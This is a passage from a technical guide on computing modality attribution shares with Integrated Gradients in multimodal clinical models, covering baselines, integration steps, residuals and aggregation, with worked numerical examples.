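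Attributions at this layer don't reflect earlier processing of the data. The health-record model takes at most 512 tokens and drops the oldest events from longer records, so those events get no attribution. Fan and colleagues used a large language model to pick out the findings about the kidneys and to extract details such as the size of a lesion, which enter the prediction model as separate features. The lesion size comes from the radiology report but enters the model separately from the text, so a researcher has to decide whether it counts as part of the report before adding up the attributions.

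A later option is to attribute to the encoder outputs, as Golovanevsky and colleagues did with their joined embeddings. This is cheap, and each modality is one list of numbers, but the result cannot show which words or pixels mattered or what the encoder discarded. The shares can change too. Suppose that one encoder squares its input, giving u = a², the other leaves its input as it is, giving v = b, and the model multiplies the results:

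F = uv = a²b

Suppose a model's output is uv, where u = a² and v = b are the encoder outputs for two modalities with inputs a and b. As a and b go from 0 to 1, so do u and v. IG at the encoder outputs gives each modality one half. At the inputs, the gradient with respect to a is 2ab, which is 2α² on the straight line a = b = α and averages 2/3. The gradient with respect to b is a², which averages 1/3. The share of a is 50% at the encoder outputs and 67% at the inputs, and both calculations satisfy completeness. They differ because a straight line at the inputs is a curve at the encoder outputs. For example, when a and b are both 0.5, u is 0.25 and v is 0.5.

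After fusion, an activation may depend on more than one modality. If a layer computes h = nv, where n comes from the notes and v from the vital signs, IG at that layer assigns the whole output to h and can't divide it between the two. RiVaT-Fuse weights the image embedding by matrices that depend partly on how complete the patient information is, so even the term that looks like the image's contribution changes when a field is missing. The last layer suitable for computing modality shares is therefore the last one at which each activation depends on a single modality. In a transformer that takes text and image tokens as one sequence, this is the embedding layer, because the first attention step mixes them.

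Attributing to an inner layer is also a problem if information can bypass that layer. Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, studied a network that uses head and eye movements to detect when a person switches tasks. They applied IG to the attention matrix, which holds the weights that set how much events influence one another. A standard transformer has several attention heads, each with its own matrix, and skip connections that carry the input past them. Setting one matrix to zero leaves the other routes open, so the reference output still contains information about the input. The attributions still add up to the difference between the actual and reference outputs, but they leave out whatever took another route. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by building a network with one attention head and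 no skip connection around it. That does not help with an existing clinical model, because removing its connections would change the model.

The modalities also have to move from baseline to patient in the same run. Xu and colleagues applied IG to the photograph while holding the patient information fixed. By completeness, the pixel attributions then sum to the difference in output between the original photograph and the blurred one. They show which regions matter but do not divide the prediction between the photograph and the patient information. The attributions from two such runs cannot simply be added. In F = n + v + 2nv, moving one input from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 1 gives it an attribution of 3. The two attributions total 6, but moving both inputs from 0 to 1 raises the output by only 4. Fan and colleagues' results cannot be added across modalities either, because they used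 IG for the words and a different method, based on Shapley values, for the structured data.

### The number of steps

The simplest way to approximate the integral is a right-hand sum, which divides the line into m equal steps and averages the gradient at the end of each step, where α = 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. In F = n + v + 2nv, the gradient for each input is 1 + 2α on the line. Its average over these points is 2 + 1/m, slightly above the true value of 2, because the gradient rises along the line and is therefore highest at the end of each step. The two attributions therefore sum to 4 + 2/m.

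| Steps | Each attribution | Total | True total | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.10 | 4.20 | 4 | 0.20 (5%) |
| 50 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 4 | 0.04 (1%) |

The residual is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output, F(x) − F(x′). Checking it takes only two extra runs of the model, one on the patient's data and one on the baseline. Better placement of the points can also reduce the residual. In this example, taking the gradient in the middle of each step gives exactly 4. Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses positions and weights suited to smooth functions, and usually needs fewer points.

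Real networks can be much harder to integrate than this. For example, an output might stay at 0 until α = 0.41, climb to 1 by α = 0.49 and then stay flat. A 10-step right-hand sum has points at 0.4 and 0.5 but none in between, so it misses the climb, giving attributions of 0 for every input and a residual of 100%. With 50 steps, four points fall on the climb.

Recent clinical papers differ widely in how many steps they use and whether they report the residual:

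| Study | Input | Output explained | Steps | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakumenko and colleagues | Vital signs; notes | Probability | 20; 25 | Not stated |
| Fan and colleagues | Words in radiology reports | Probability | 50 | Not stated in the methods |
| Yu and colleagues | ECG | Difference between two logits | 128 | At most 15% in the examples kept |
| Xu and colleagues, 8 patients | Retinal photograph | Expected grade; two logits | 256 | Below 2.6% in all 24 results |
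| Xu and colleagues, 24 patients | Retinal photograph | Expected grade; two logits | 32 | Above 10% in 24 of 72 results |

Xu and colleagues used Gaussian quadrature with 32 points, and a third of their results still had a residual above 10%. For one patient, the sum of the attributions differed from the logit change of 3.3 by 0.77. The mortality ensemble is a different network, so 20 or 25 steps may have been enough for it, but readers can't tell without a reported residual.

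Yu and colleagues discarded any example with a residual above 15%. That is reasonable when choosing a few ECGs as illustrations, but when averaging over patients it would remove the cases where the model's output changes most abruptly. Increasing the number of steps for those patients is better than dropping them.

A small residual does not guarantee accurate shares, because errors can cancel. For example, if F = a² + 2b − b² and both inputs go from 0 to 1, the true attributions are 1 and 1. A 10-step right-hand sum gives 1.1 and 0.9, a 55/45 split. The total is still exactly 2, so the residual is zero. A better check is to double the number of steps and see whether the modality shares change.

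Even perfectly accurate attributions can be a poor explanation. The residual would be just as small if the researcher had explained the wrong class, started from an unsuitable baseline, or used a model that predicts death from a hospital's stamp on the X-ray. With exact integration, the residual is zero for all three models in the previous section, although they respond quite differently to losing a modality. Xu and colleagues also distinguish accurate attributions from good explanations, and describe completeness as a check on an accounting identity.

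### When the output barely differs from the baseline's

A modality's share is its attribution divided by F(x) − F(x′), so the divisor is close to zero when the patient's output is close to the baseline's. For the healthy patient above, the expected grade was 0.00026 lower for the real photograph than for the blurred copy, on a scale from 0 to 4. The integration was accurate, with a residual of 0.8%. But if a model with two modalities had this same difference of −0.00026, with attributions of 0.00100 and −0.00126, their shares would be −385% and 485%. Dividing by the sum of absolute values instead would give 44% and 56%, which look normal but still describe a change too small to matter.

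The relative residual has the same weakness. For another healthy patient, the output difference was −0.00033 and the residual was 116%, yet the attributions were off by only 0.0004 of a grade. Xu and colleagues therefore report both the absolute and the relative residual. A study of modality shares can set a minimum output difference in advance, report how many patients fall below it, and give those patients' attributions in the units of the output instead of as percentages.

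Switching to the logit often makes the difference larger. The first healthy patient's referral logit changed by 5.3, while the probability changed by less than 0.001. The shares are numerically stable on the logit, but they explain a fall in risk from below 0.1% to 0.0004%. If the study is about decisions, it may be more honest to report that the photograph made no practical difference to this patient's risk.

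### Cost on long records

Perturbation methods, which change or delete inputs and run the model again, need many runs on a long record. The notes branch of the mortality ensemble accepts up to 8,192 tokens, so deleting each token in turn could take 8,192 runs for one patient. IG with 25 steps takes 25 gradient calculations, each needing roughly as much compute as three ordinary runs. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* chose IG mainly because its compute depends on the number of steps and not on the length of the record. This holds for the number of calculations, but each one takes longer on a longer record.

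SHAP and other methods based on Shapley values need even more computation. For their detailed image analyses, Xu and colleagues divided each photograph into about 96 regions and replaced them one after another in 32 different orders. This takes about 3,000 model runs per output, compared with 256 gradient calculations for IG.

IG loses its computational advantage if the researcher only wants to compare whole modalities. Three modalities have just eight combinations of present and absent, so calculating their exact Shapley values takes eight runs, fewer than even a 20-step IG analysis. IG is worth the extra computation when the same calculation also has to show which words, pixels or hours account for each modality's total.

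## Choosing a baseline for each modality

IG divides the change in output from the baseline to the patient's data among the inputs, so changing the baseline changes the total to be divided. In the model F = n + v + 2nv, a patient at (1,1) and a baseline of (0,0) gave the notes and the vital signs an attribution of 2 each. If the notes baseline is 1 instead and the vital signs baseline stays at 0, the value for the notes stays at 1 along the whole line from baseline to patient, so their attribution is 0. The gradient for the vital signs is 1 + 2n = 3 along that line, so their attribution is 3. Completeness still holds, because the attributions sum to 3 and F(1,1) − F(1,0) = 4 − 1 = 3.

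Both splits are correct. The first compares the patient with someone who has neither finding, and the second with someone who has the same notes and differs only in the vital signs. If the notes baseline is b and the vital signs baseline is 0, the notes get 2(1 − b) and the vital signs get 2 + b:

| Notes baseline b | Notes | Vital signs | Notes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
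| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0% |

A modality tends to get a large share of the attribution when its baseline is far from the patient's data in a direction the model responds to. Using a distant baseline for one modality and a close one for another is therefore enough to skew the profile. Running IG separately for each modality, with the other held at the patient's own value, doesn't fix this because it counts the interaction between modalities twice.

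*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the interaction as a separate term. Its method runs a classifier of images and text on four inputs: the original pair, a reference pair, and the two pairs that combine one original with one reference. Applied to the model above with a reference of (0,0), the method gives 1 to the notes, 1 to the vital signs and 2 to the interaction. With a reference of (1,0), it gives 0 to the notes, 3 to the vital signs and 0 to the interaction.

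Hasić and colleagues also tested what happens as a modality approaches its reference, by erasing chest X-rays in steps of 10% while leaving the reports intact. The image's share fell towards 0 and the text's share rose towards 100%. A completely blank image is identical to its reference and gets no attribution, so the text's share must be 100% for any model whose output still changes with the text. They note that this rise doesn't mean the text has become stronger evidence.

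### Zero, mean and blurred baselines

Researchers often set every baseline to zero, but zero means something different in each modality. A pixel of 0 is usually black. A laboratory value of 0 is the cohort average if the developers standardised the data, and usually impossible if they did not. For example, if the mean sodium is 139 and the standard deviation is 5, a sodium of 0 is about 28 standard deviations below the mean. An ECG of zeros is a flat line, which in a patient would suggest that the heart had stopped. A token embedding of zeros normally doesn't correspond to any word.

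For a model that takes standardised laboratory values, an X-ray and notes, an all-zero baseline describes someone with average blood results, a black X-ray and notes with no words. The baseline's laboratory values are close to the patient's own, but its X-ray and notes are far outside the training data, which tends to lower the laboratory values' share of the attribution.

A black baseline can also hide dark findings. A pixel that is black in the patient's image gets an attribution of exactly 0, even if making it brighter would change the output sharply. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues point out in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) that this is a particular problem in medicine, where disease can appear as the absence of something. An X-ray of a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) can lack a normal lung boundary, and oesophageal manometry, which records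 pressure along the gullet as an image, can lack the normal pressure waves. The values in those areas are low, so they are close to a zero baseline.

A mean baseline compares the patient with an average one. This is usually a realistic starting point for laboratory values and vital signs, but the attributions depend on which group supplies the average. Suppose the logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of lactate, and the patient's lactate is 4. The attribution is 0.75 if the baseline is an intensive-care average of 2.5, and 1.5 if it is a healthy value of 1. Using healthy values for the laboratory tests and the intensive-care average for the vital signs would therefore increase the laboratory tests' share of the attribution.

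Averages work less well as baselines for images and signals. The mean of many chest X-rays is a blurred image that matches no real patient, and the mean of many ECGs whose beats don't line up is nearly flat.

For text and coded records, the baseline can be an average embedding. *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026) used the mean embedding of the validation set for transformers that process sequences of health-record codes, to keep the points between the baseline and the patient close to typical sequences. The models predicted new heart failure in MIMIC-IV and early death in the Malmö Diet and Cancer cohort.

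Using the mean embedding as the baseline improved comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction drops when the highest-ranked tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it drops when only those tokens are kept. These results support using the mean embedding to find which tokens matter within a record, but neither score tests the attribution totals for whole modalities.

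Zero and mean baselines can give a modality very different total attributions when part of its embedding is the same for every patient. Suppose an encoder outputs between 4.9 and 5.1 for every patient, with a mean of 5.0, and the classifier gives this output a weight of 1. With a zero baseline, the modality gets an attribution of about 5 for each patient, although it barely helps to tell patients apart. With a mean baseline, it gets at most 0.1. Golovanevsky and colleagues describe IG baselines as "typically zero". If they used zero here, that is one possible reason why demographics had a large share of the attribution in their mortality analysis without improving the contrastive model's predictions.

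Language models also have special tokens that can serve as a baseline. A padding token fills the unused space after a short text, and the model normally ignores those positions. If a researcher replaces the words in a patient's note with padding and the model still processes those positions, the input is unlike anything in training. A mask token hides a word that the model must predict during training, so it is a more typical input for models trained this way. But it usually replaces only a small fraction of the words, so a note made entirely of mask tokens is still unusual.

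A blurred copy of the patient's image keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail. This baseline suits the small haemorrhages of diabetic eye disease, which disappear when the photograph is blurred. An enlarged heart remains visible in a blurred X-ray, so it gets little attribution even if it raised the predicted risk. A blurred image is also much closer to the original than an empty text is to a full note, which can bias the attribution shares towards the notes.

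### Samples from the data

Instead of choosing a single baseline, expected gradients uses real cases as baselines and averages the results. Gabriel Erion and colleagues published this variant of IG in 2021:

EGᵢ(x) = average of IGᵢ(x, x′) over baselines x′ drawn from the data

The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output for the reference cases. For each gradient calculation, the software usually draws a random reference case and a random point on the line between that case and x, which avoids a full IG run for every reference case.

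We now compare the patient with a group of ten reference patients. The model is again n + v + 2nv, and the patient is at (1,1). Two of the reference patients have both findings, six have only the finding in the notes, and two have neither.

| Reference patients | Notes | Vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with both findings | 0 | 0 |
| 6 with the notes finding only | 0 | 3 |
| 2 with neither | 2 | 2 |
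| Average of all 10 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

With the reference patients as the baseline, the notes get 15% of the attribution and the vital signs get 85%. The split for the same patient was 50/50 with a baseline of (0,0). The notes get less with the reference patients because most of them have the same finding in their notes. This baseline helps explain why a patient's risk is higher than that of other patients on the ward, but it can give a common finding a small share even if that finding adds a lot to everyone's risk.

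*FRInGe* (2026) reviews earlier work on baselines and reports that averaging over many references reduces the dependence on any single one and makes attributions more stable in practice. The researcher still has to choose the reference group, and the attribution shares would differ depending on whether that group was survivors, all intensive-care patients or healthy volunteers.

Even when each baseline is a real case, the interpolated points between the baseline and the input are not. The midpoint between two chest X-rays overlays two different chests, and the midpoint between two notes has the average of two unrelated word embeddings at each position. The notes, X-ray and laboratory values should at least come from the same reference patient, or the baseline may pair a report of clear lungs with an X-ray of pneumonia.

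Expected gradients can also need many samples. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models that answer multiple-choice medical questions, using other questions as references. For one of the models, a calculation with 1,024 references and 1,024 samples failed their checks on whether repeated runs gave similar rankings, so they had to average three such calculations, each with its own references.

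### A healthy counterfactual

A healthy counterfactual is an artificial version of the patient's image with the disease removed. Using it as the baseline compares the patient with the same patient in good health, which is often the comparison a clinician has in mind. Geiger and colleagues argue that a medical baseline should meet three conditions, which they call semantic missingness: the model finds little evidence of the disease in it, it is a plausible medical image, and it is close to the patient's image. A black image may meet the first condition, but it is not a plausible medical image.

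They generated counterfactuals in two ways. One compresses the image into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier's output moves towards "healthy", and turns the code back into an image. The other adds noise to the image and removes it again with a diffusion model trained to produce healthy images, without using the classifier. They compared these baselines with standard ones on manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans in which the diseased area was marked. The table gives the percentage of attribution that fell outside the marked area, so lower is better.

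| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| All ones | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| Blurred copy | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Random noise | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| 50 training images (expected gradients) | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| Mean of healthy images | 81 | 91 | 83 |
| Counterfactual, compressed code | 72 | 88 | 61 |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 75 | 85 | 60 |

The counterfactuals did best overall, although a blurred copy came close on chest X-rays. An average healthy image did worse than a black one on brain MRI, so a healthy baseline isn't enough on its own, and matching the patient's own anatomy also helps.

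These results concern where attribution falls within an image, and a model may use information outside the diseased area. Geiger and colleagues kept only the attributions inside the marked area and replaced pixels in order of importance, but the classifier's confidence did not fall quickly on any of the datasets. They could not tell whether the classifier was using other parts of the image or the replaced pixels had made the image so unusual that the test was unreliable.

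A counterfactual baseline can also hide inputs that the model uses. If the generator removes the pneumonia but leaves a hospital's stamp unchanged, xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 for every pixel of the stamp. The stamp then gets no attribution even if it raises the predicted risk, so the attribution map looks cleaner but is a less reliable guide to the model.

For modality shares, the main difficulty is treating the other modalities in the same way. A generator that uses the classifier's feedback is optimised to produce an image that lowers the output, so the image's total attribution is likely to be large. If the baseline for the notes is an unoptimised mean embedding, the shares will tilt towards the image. For a healthy patient, they will tilt away from it, because the counterfactual X-ray should be almost identical to the original and the image will therefore get almost no attribution.

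Hasić and colleagues reduce this imbalance by searching for changes to the image and text together, but don't remove it. The classifier guides their text edits at two stages and their image edits at only one, and they acknowledge that this can affect the references. The search can also succeed by changing only one modality, in which case the other gets zero attribution.

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing a baseline on the decision boundary, where the classifier favours neither class. The method searches for such points and picks a suitable one for each input. It was tested on synthetic data. In a mortality model, such a baseline has a predicted risk of 50%, which a clinician would find alarming. Suppose that the average risk is 10%, a logit of −2.2, and a patient's risk is 30%, a logit of −0.85. The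 attributions sum to +1.35 if the baseline has the average risk, but to −0.85 if it is on the decision boundary, which makes the patient's data appear mostly reassuring.

### The model's code for a missing modality

Many clinical models can make a prediction when a modality is missing because their developers chose a substitute for it. With this substitute as the baseline, Integrated Gradients compares having the modality with not having it. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) does the same with Shapley values for whole modalities, replacing an absent modality with the value the model's own strategy for missing data would supply.

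If the training data included cases with missing modalities, then a baseline that marks a modality as missing resembles inputs the model was trained on. The points between that baseline and the real input may not, because each modality in the training data is either present or missing. This baseline suits a hospital that wants to know how the prediction would differ during an imaging outage, although running the model once without the image would show that directly.

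The missing code depends on the model. *Learning Missing Modal Electronic Health Records with Unified Multi-modal Data Embedding* (2023) describes HAIM, a clinical model that joins the outputs of several encoders and fills in zeros for a missing modality, so its missing code is a block of zeros. In a model trained without missing modalities, the same zeros may not correspond to any input. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) raises this problem for inner layers in general, and avoids it by choosing a baseline at the input and running it through the earlier layers. For an X-ray encoder, that means encoding a reference image and using the result as the baseline embedding.

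A model may also encode a missing modality in two parts. The model in *Interpretable Alzheimer's Diagnosis via Multimodal Fusion of Regional Brain Experts* (2025) replaces a missing scan's values with the training-set median and switches off that scan's weight in the fusion step. A baseline that represents a patient without the scan therefore needs both changes, because median values with the weight left on represent a patient whose scan has those values.

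A small example shows how much this can matter. Let m be 1 if the patient had an X-ray and 0 otherwise, let u be 1 if the X-ray shows pneumonia, and let n be a finding in the notes:

F = n + m + u

For a patient with all three equal to 1, and a notes baseline of 0, the notes get 1. If the X-ray baseline is "missing" (m = 0, u = 0), the X-ray gets 2 and its share is 67%. If the baseline is a normal X-ray (m = 1, u = 0), the X-ray gets 1 and its share is 50%. The extra 1 under the "missing" baseline is credit for having had an X-ray at all. That credit can reflect something real about the patient, and *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) treats which modalities were recorded as clinical information. But a reader who sees 67% will probably assume that all of it came from the image.

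### How much the choice changes the result

Achara and colleagues explained the gap between the lower and upper probabilities that their models give each answer, which measures uncertainty. They wrote questions about fictional diseases in which one test result distinguished between two plausible answers. For one question, they measured the percentage of total attribution, ignoring signs, that went to the result's eight tokens.

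The test result got 2.07% of the attribution when 128 training questions were used as references, and 52.59% when the reference was the same question with the test result removed. In the second comparison, most tokens were the same in the question and the reference, so they could get no attribution. Achara and colleagues describe this as a different attribution task and do not treat the higher figure as an improvement.

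The second reference had a further problem. Removing the test result shortened the text, so the two versions had to be aligned before IG could compare them position by position. When the model processed both versions normally, adding the test result reduced the gap between the probabilities by 0.479. Measured from the aligned reference, adding it increased the gap by 0.003. The attributions summed to this second change with an error of about 0.00001, so the calculation was accurate. But the 52.59% is a share of attributions that together account for only that 0.003 change, which had little to do with the effect of the test result.

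For ordinary photographs, the choice of colour for a plain baseline seems to matter little. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried twelve baselines on two image classifiers, including plain images in black, white, the mean colour and the median colour. Scores for how well the attributions ranked the pixels stayed within 4% of the average for these plain-coloured baselines, and scores for how well they outlined the object stayed within 8.4%.

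Other baselines had larger effects, but these differed between the two classifiers. Uniform random noise reduced the overlap with the object by 31% on the first classifier and gave the best overlap on the second. Gaussian noise reduced the overlap by three quarters on the first and hardly changed it on the second. Scrambled versions of the image reduced it by 56% to 80% on the first and by at most 15% on the second.

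The stability with plain colours may not apply to standard IG, because Myana and colleagues tested their own variant, which distributes each change in output according to the squared gradients. It doesn't multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel can get attribution even from a black baseline. For standard IG, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a larger effect of the baseline across 500 photographs. DiffID, a quality score for which higher is better, was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

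A modality's share can change with the baseline even when the quality score stays the same. Myana and colleagues note that their ranking scores ignore the size of the attributions. Suppose the attributions for an X-ray's pixels total 0.5 with one baseline and 1.5 with another, in the same order of importance, while those for the notes total 1.5 with both. The ranking score stays the same, but the X-ray's share rises from 25% to 50%. Studies of photographs alone can't detect this, because a single modality's share is always 100%.

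The choice of baseline should matter less when a model depends almost entirely on one modality. Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier to name the digit in an image and ignore a number in the accompanying text. Their method gave the image 88% of the attribution, and InterSHAP, an earlier method that doesn't use their generated references, gave it 91%. Clinical models that draw on several modalities are likely to be more sensitive to the choice of baseline.

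### Selecting baselines and reporting the range

The first step is to write down the comparison in words, before computing any shares. Sarpong and Commey sum up the purpose of a reference in three words: "Compared to what?" For the intensive-care model with notes, an hourly record and an X-ray, the answer could be one of these:

| Comparison | Notes | Hourly record | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients in the unit | Notes of sampled patients | Records of the same patients | X-rays of the same patients |
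| The same patient in good health | Abnormal findings rewritten as normal | Healthy values | Healthy counterfactual |
| Data not available | The model's missing code | The model's missing code | The model's missing code |

Each row uses the same kind of comparison for every modality. Mixing rows is sometimes unavoidable, for example if the model has no code for marking the hourly record as missing. The report should then state which modality has the different baseline and in which direction this is likely to shift the attribution shares.

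The next step is to choose two or three defensible baselines for each modality and test them. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) did this in *DocXEval* for models that process scanned documents. They replaced 10% to 80% of the words and image patches with baseline values, tried every combination of baselines across the modalities, and measured how far the model's performance fell. They then chose the baselines that caused the smallest drop, because they reasoned that all baselines remove information and any extra drop probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. For one model, these were the mean image, the mask token for text and a zero embedding for the position of words on the page.

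The test is useful for ruling out baselines that disrupt the model, but researchers shouldn't use it to make the final choice. A very lightly blurred X-ray would barely disrupt the model because almost nothing has been removed, and for the same reason the X-ray would get almost no attribution. Recording the model's output at each baseline also helps, because a baseline meant to represent a healthy patient is unsuitable if the model predicts a 70% risk of death. If a baseline had to be cut, padded or aligned, researchers should run the model on it before and after that step. This would have exposed the problem with the aligned question.

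The last step is to run IG with each combination and report the range of shares. In F = n + v + 2nv, let the baselines for the notes and the vital signs each be 0 or 0.5:

| Notes baseline | Vital signs baseline | Notes | Vital signs | Notes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 71% |

The notes' share ranges from 29% to 71% depending on the baselines, so these results don't show that either modality contributed more. The extremes come from the mismatched baselines, and both matched pairs give 50%. The matched pairs agree because this model treats its two inputs identically, and they won't always agree this closely in other models.

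Each share is exact for its own baseline, so the range is not a confidence interval. A report should list the share for each baseline next to the overall range. Three modalities with three baselines each give 27 combinations, or 1,350 gradient calculations per patient at 50 steps. If that is too many for the whole test set, the researcher can run the matched combinations on every patient and all 27 on a random sample.

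## Adding attributions up to modality shares

Once the output, layer and baselines are chosen, IG produces one attribution for every input of every patient, but a published profile usually has only one share per modality. To compute the shares, a researcher has to decide whether to keep the signs of the attributions, at what level to take absolute values, and whether to average over patients before or after taking them. Each decision can change the shares as much as the baseline can.

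### Signed and absolute sums

Suppose the notes contain two findings, with attributions of +3 and −3, and the vital signs contain one, with +1. A modality's signed share is the sum of its attributions divided by the sum over all modalities. Its absolute share is calculated the same way, but from the absolute values of the attributions.

| | Notes | Vital signs | Notes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 1 | 0% |
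| Absolute sum | 6 | 1 | 86% |

The notes made no net difference to this prediction, but they contain the two findings with the largest attributions. For example, "septic shock" might have raised the predicted risk and "responding to antibiotics" might have lowered it by the same amount. A clinician who used the signed share to decide what to read would skip the notes and miss both findings.

Signed sums preserve completeness. Here they total 1, the change in the output from the baseline. The absolute values total 7, which doesn't correspond to any change in the output. However, absolute shares always lie between 0% and 100%, while signed shares can reach extreme values when the output barely differs from the baseline output.

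Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) designed *MM-SHAP* to measure how much a model of images and text uses each modality. It sums the absolute Shapley values of the text tokens and of the image patches separately, then reports each sum as a share of the total. They ignore the sign because they want to know whether the model uses a token, regardless of whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

An "absolute share" can also be computed from the absolute value of each modality's total contribution instead of each input's, as Bakumenko and colleagues did. In the example above, this gives the notes |0| / (|0| + |1|) = 0%, the same as the signed share. Researchers can also take absolute values at levels in between, such as the word. If two numbers in a word's embedding have attributions of +0.4 and −0.3, the word contributes 0.1 to the absolute sum when the researcher adds them first, and 0.7 when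 the researcher takes absolute values first. An absolute share therefore has little meaning unless the report states the level at which the researcher took absolute values.

### The number of inputs

Summing absolute attributions tends to give larger shares to modalities with many inputs. For example, if a modality has 1,000 inputs, each with an attribution of +0.01 or −0.01 at random, its absolute sum is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Its signed sum typically has a size of about 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.3, because most of the positive and negative values cancel. If the only other input is a single laboratory value with an attribution of 1, the modality has an absolute share of 91%, even though its net effect is typically less than a third of the laboratory value's.

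The gap between the absolute sum and the signed sum widens with the number of inputs n, because the absolute sum grows in proportion to n and the signed sum only in proportion to √n. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs. If each had an attribution of 0.0001 with a random sign, the absolute sum would be about 5 and the signed sum would typically be about 0.02 in magnitude.

Dividing each modality's sum by its number of inputs can overcorrect for size. For example, adding a wide black border to an X-ray would lower the average attribution per pixel, even if the border had no effect on the prediction. *OmniTrace* (2026) measured size bias in a method that uses a language model's attention weights to trace its output back to the source material. Larger source passages got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.51, but the effect of leaving a passage out had a correlation of only 0.09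 with its size. Dividing the scores by the number of tokens changed the correlation between score and size to −0.60, so the researchers kept the plain sums and reported the bias.

Having many inputs doesn't always inflate a modality's share. In the same study, images made up 74% of the source tokens but received 47% of the attention, which matched their measured effect of 47% to 48%.

Making the units comparable before taking absolute values is safer. Parcalabescu and Frank cut the image into more, smaller patches when the text was longer, so that both modalities had similar numbers of units. Most of their examples used 16 patches. A clinical study could sum the attributions within each region of the X-ray, each sentence of the notes and each vital sign, then take the absolute values of those sums. Random variation between neighbouring pixels would mostly cancel within a region, while a region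 that raised the predicted risk and another that lowered it would both still count.

### Averaging over patients

The same choice comes up when a study combines patients. Suppose the X-ray has an attribution of +2 for one patient and −2 for another, and the notes have +1 for both. If the researcher averages first and then takes absolute values, the X-ray gets 0 and the notes get 1, so the X-ray's share is 0%. If the researcher takes absolute values first and then averages, the X-ray gets 2 and the notes get 1, so its share is 67%.

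Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI*, predicted children's cognitive test scores from structural, resting-state and task-based brain scans. A separate network handled each kind of scan and also took in covariates such as age, household income and scanner identity. For each input, they averaged the signed attributions over the test participants, then over five splits of the data, and only then took the absolute value. They state that this lets attributions of opposite sign from different participants cancel out, so the score measures net attribution and not the average importance for individuals.

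With some baselines, attributions almost entirely cancel when averaged over a group. In a linear model, an input x with weight w has an attribution of w × (x − x′), where x′ is the baseline. If x′ is the group's average, the attributions average exactly zero over the group, however large w is. On standardised data, Rahman and colleagues used a baseline of zero, which for a continuous variable such as age is the average of the training data. The model encoded scanner identity as one column per scanner, with a 1 for children scanned on it and a 0 for everyone else. With a baseline of zero, the nonzero attributions of such a column in a linear model all have the same sign, so they can't cancel.

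Scanner identity came first among the covariates in all 27 of the study's rankings. Rahman and colleagues warn that its score is a sum over many columns and may partly reflect their number. The lack of cancellation may have raised the score further, but the size of this effect is unknown because the networks are not linear and the ranking also includes two other gradient-based scores. Rahman and colleagues also scaled the imaging and covariate scores separately so, as they point out, the results can't show how much the predictions depended on the scans compared with the covariates.

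Averaging shares across patients has a similar problem. Suppose one patient has attributions of 9 for the notes and 1 for the vital signs, and another has 0.1 and 0.9. The notes' share is 90% for the first patient and 10% for the second, so the average is 50%. Pooling the attributions before dividing gives 9.1 / 11 = 83%. The average counts both patients equally, even though the second patient's output hardly moved from the baseline, while the pooled figure almost entirely reflects the first patient.

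Patients who lack a modality can also distort the average. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* hid up to four modalities from a model and filled the gaps using five methods. Depending on the method, 12% to 23% of the absolute attribution went to the hidden modalities. A study can avoid this by calculating the average separately for patients with complete data.

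### How IG divides an interaction

Input counts can affect signed shares too, through interactions. Let the model multiply a finding in the notes by two vital signs:

F = n · v₁ · v₂

Suppose a model's output is the product of three inputs, two from vital signs and one from the notes. All three are 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient. On the straight line between them, every input equals α, so the gradient for each input is α × α = α². The average of α² as α goes from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so each input gets an attribution of 1/3. The vital signs therefore get 2/3 in total and the notes get 1/3, even though setting either modality to its baseline makes the output 0.

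Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, give the general rule. When the baseline is zero, IG divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. These four models all have an output of 1 for the patient and 0 without either modality:

| Model | Notes under IG | Vital signs under IG |
|---|---|---|
| n · v | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| n · v₁ · v₂ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| n · v² | 1/3 | 2/3 |
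| n · v₁ · v₂ · … · v₉ | 1/10 | 9/10 |

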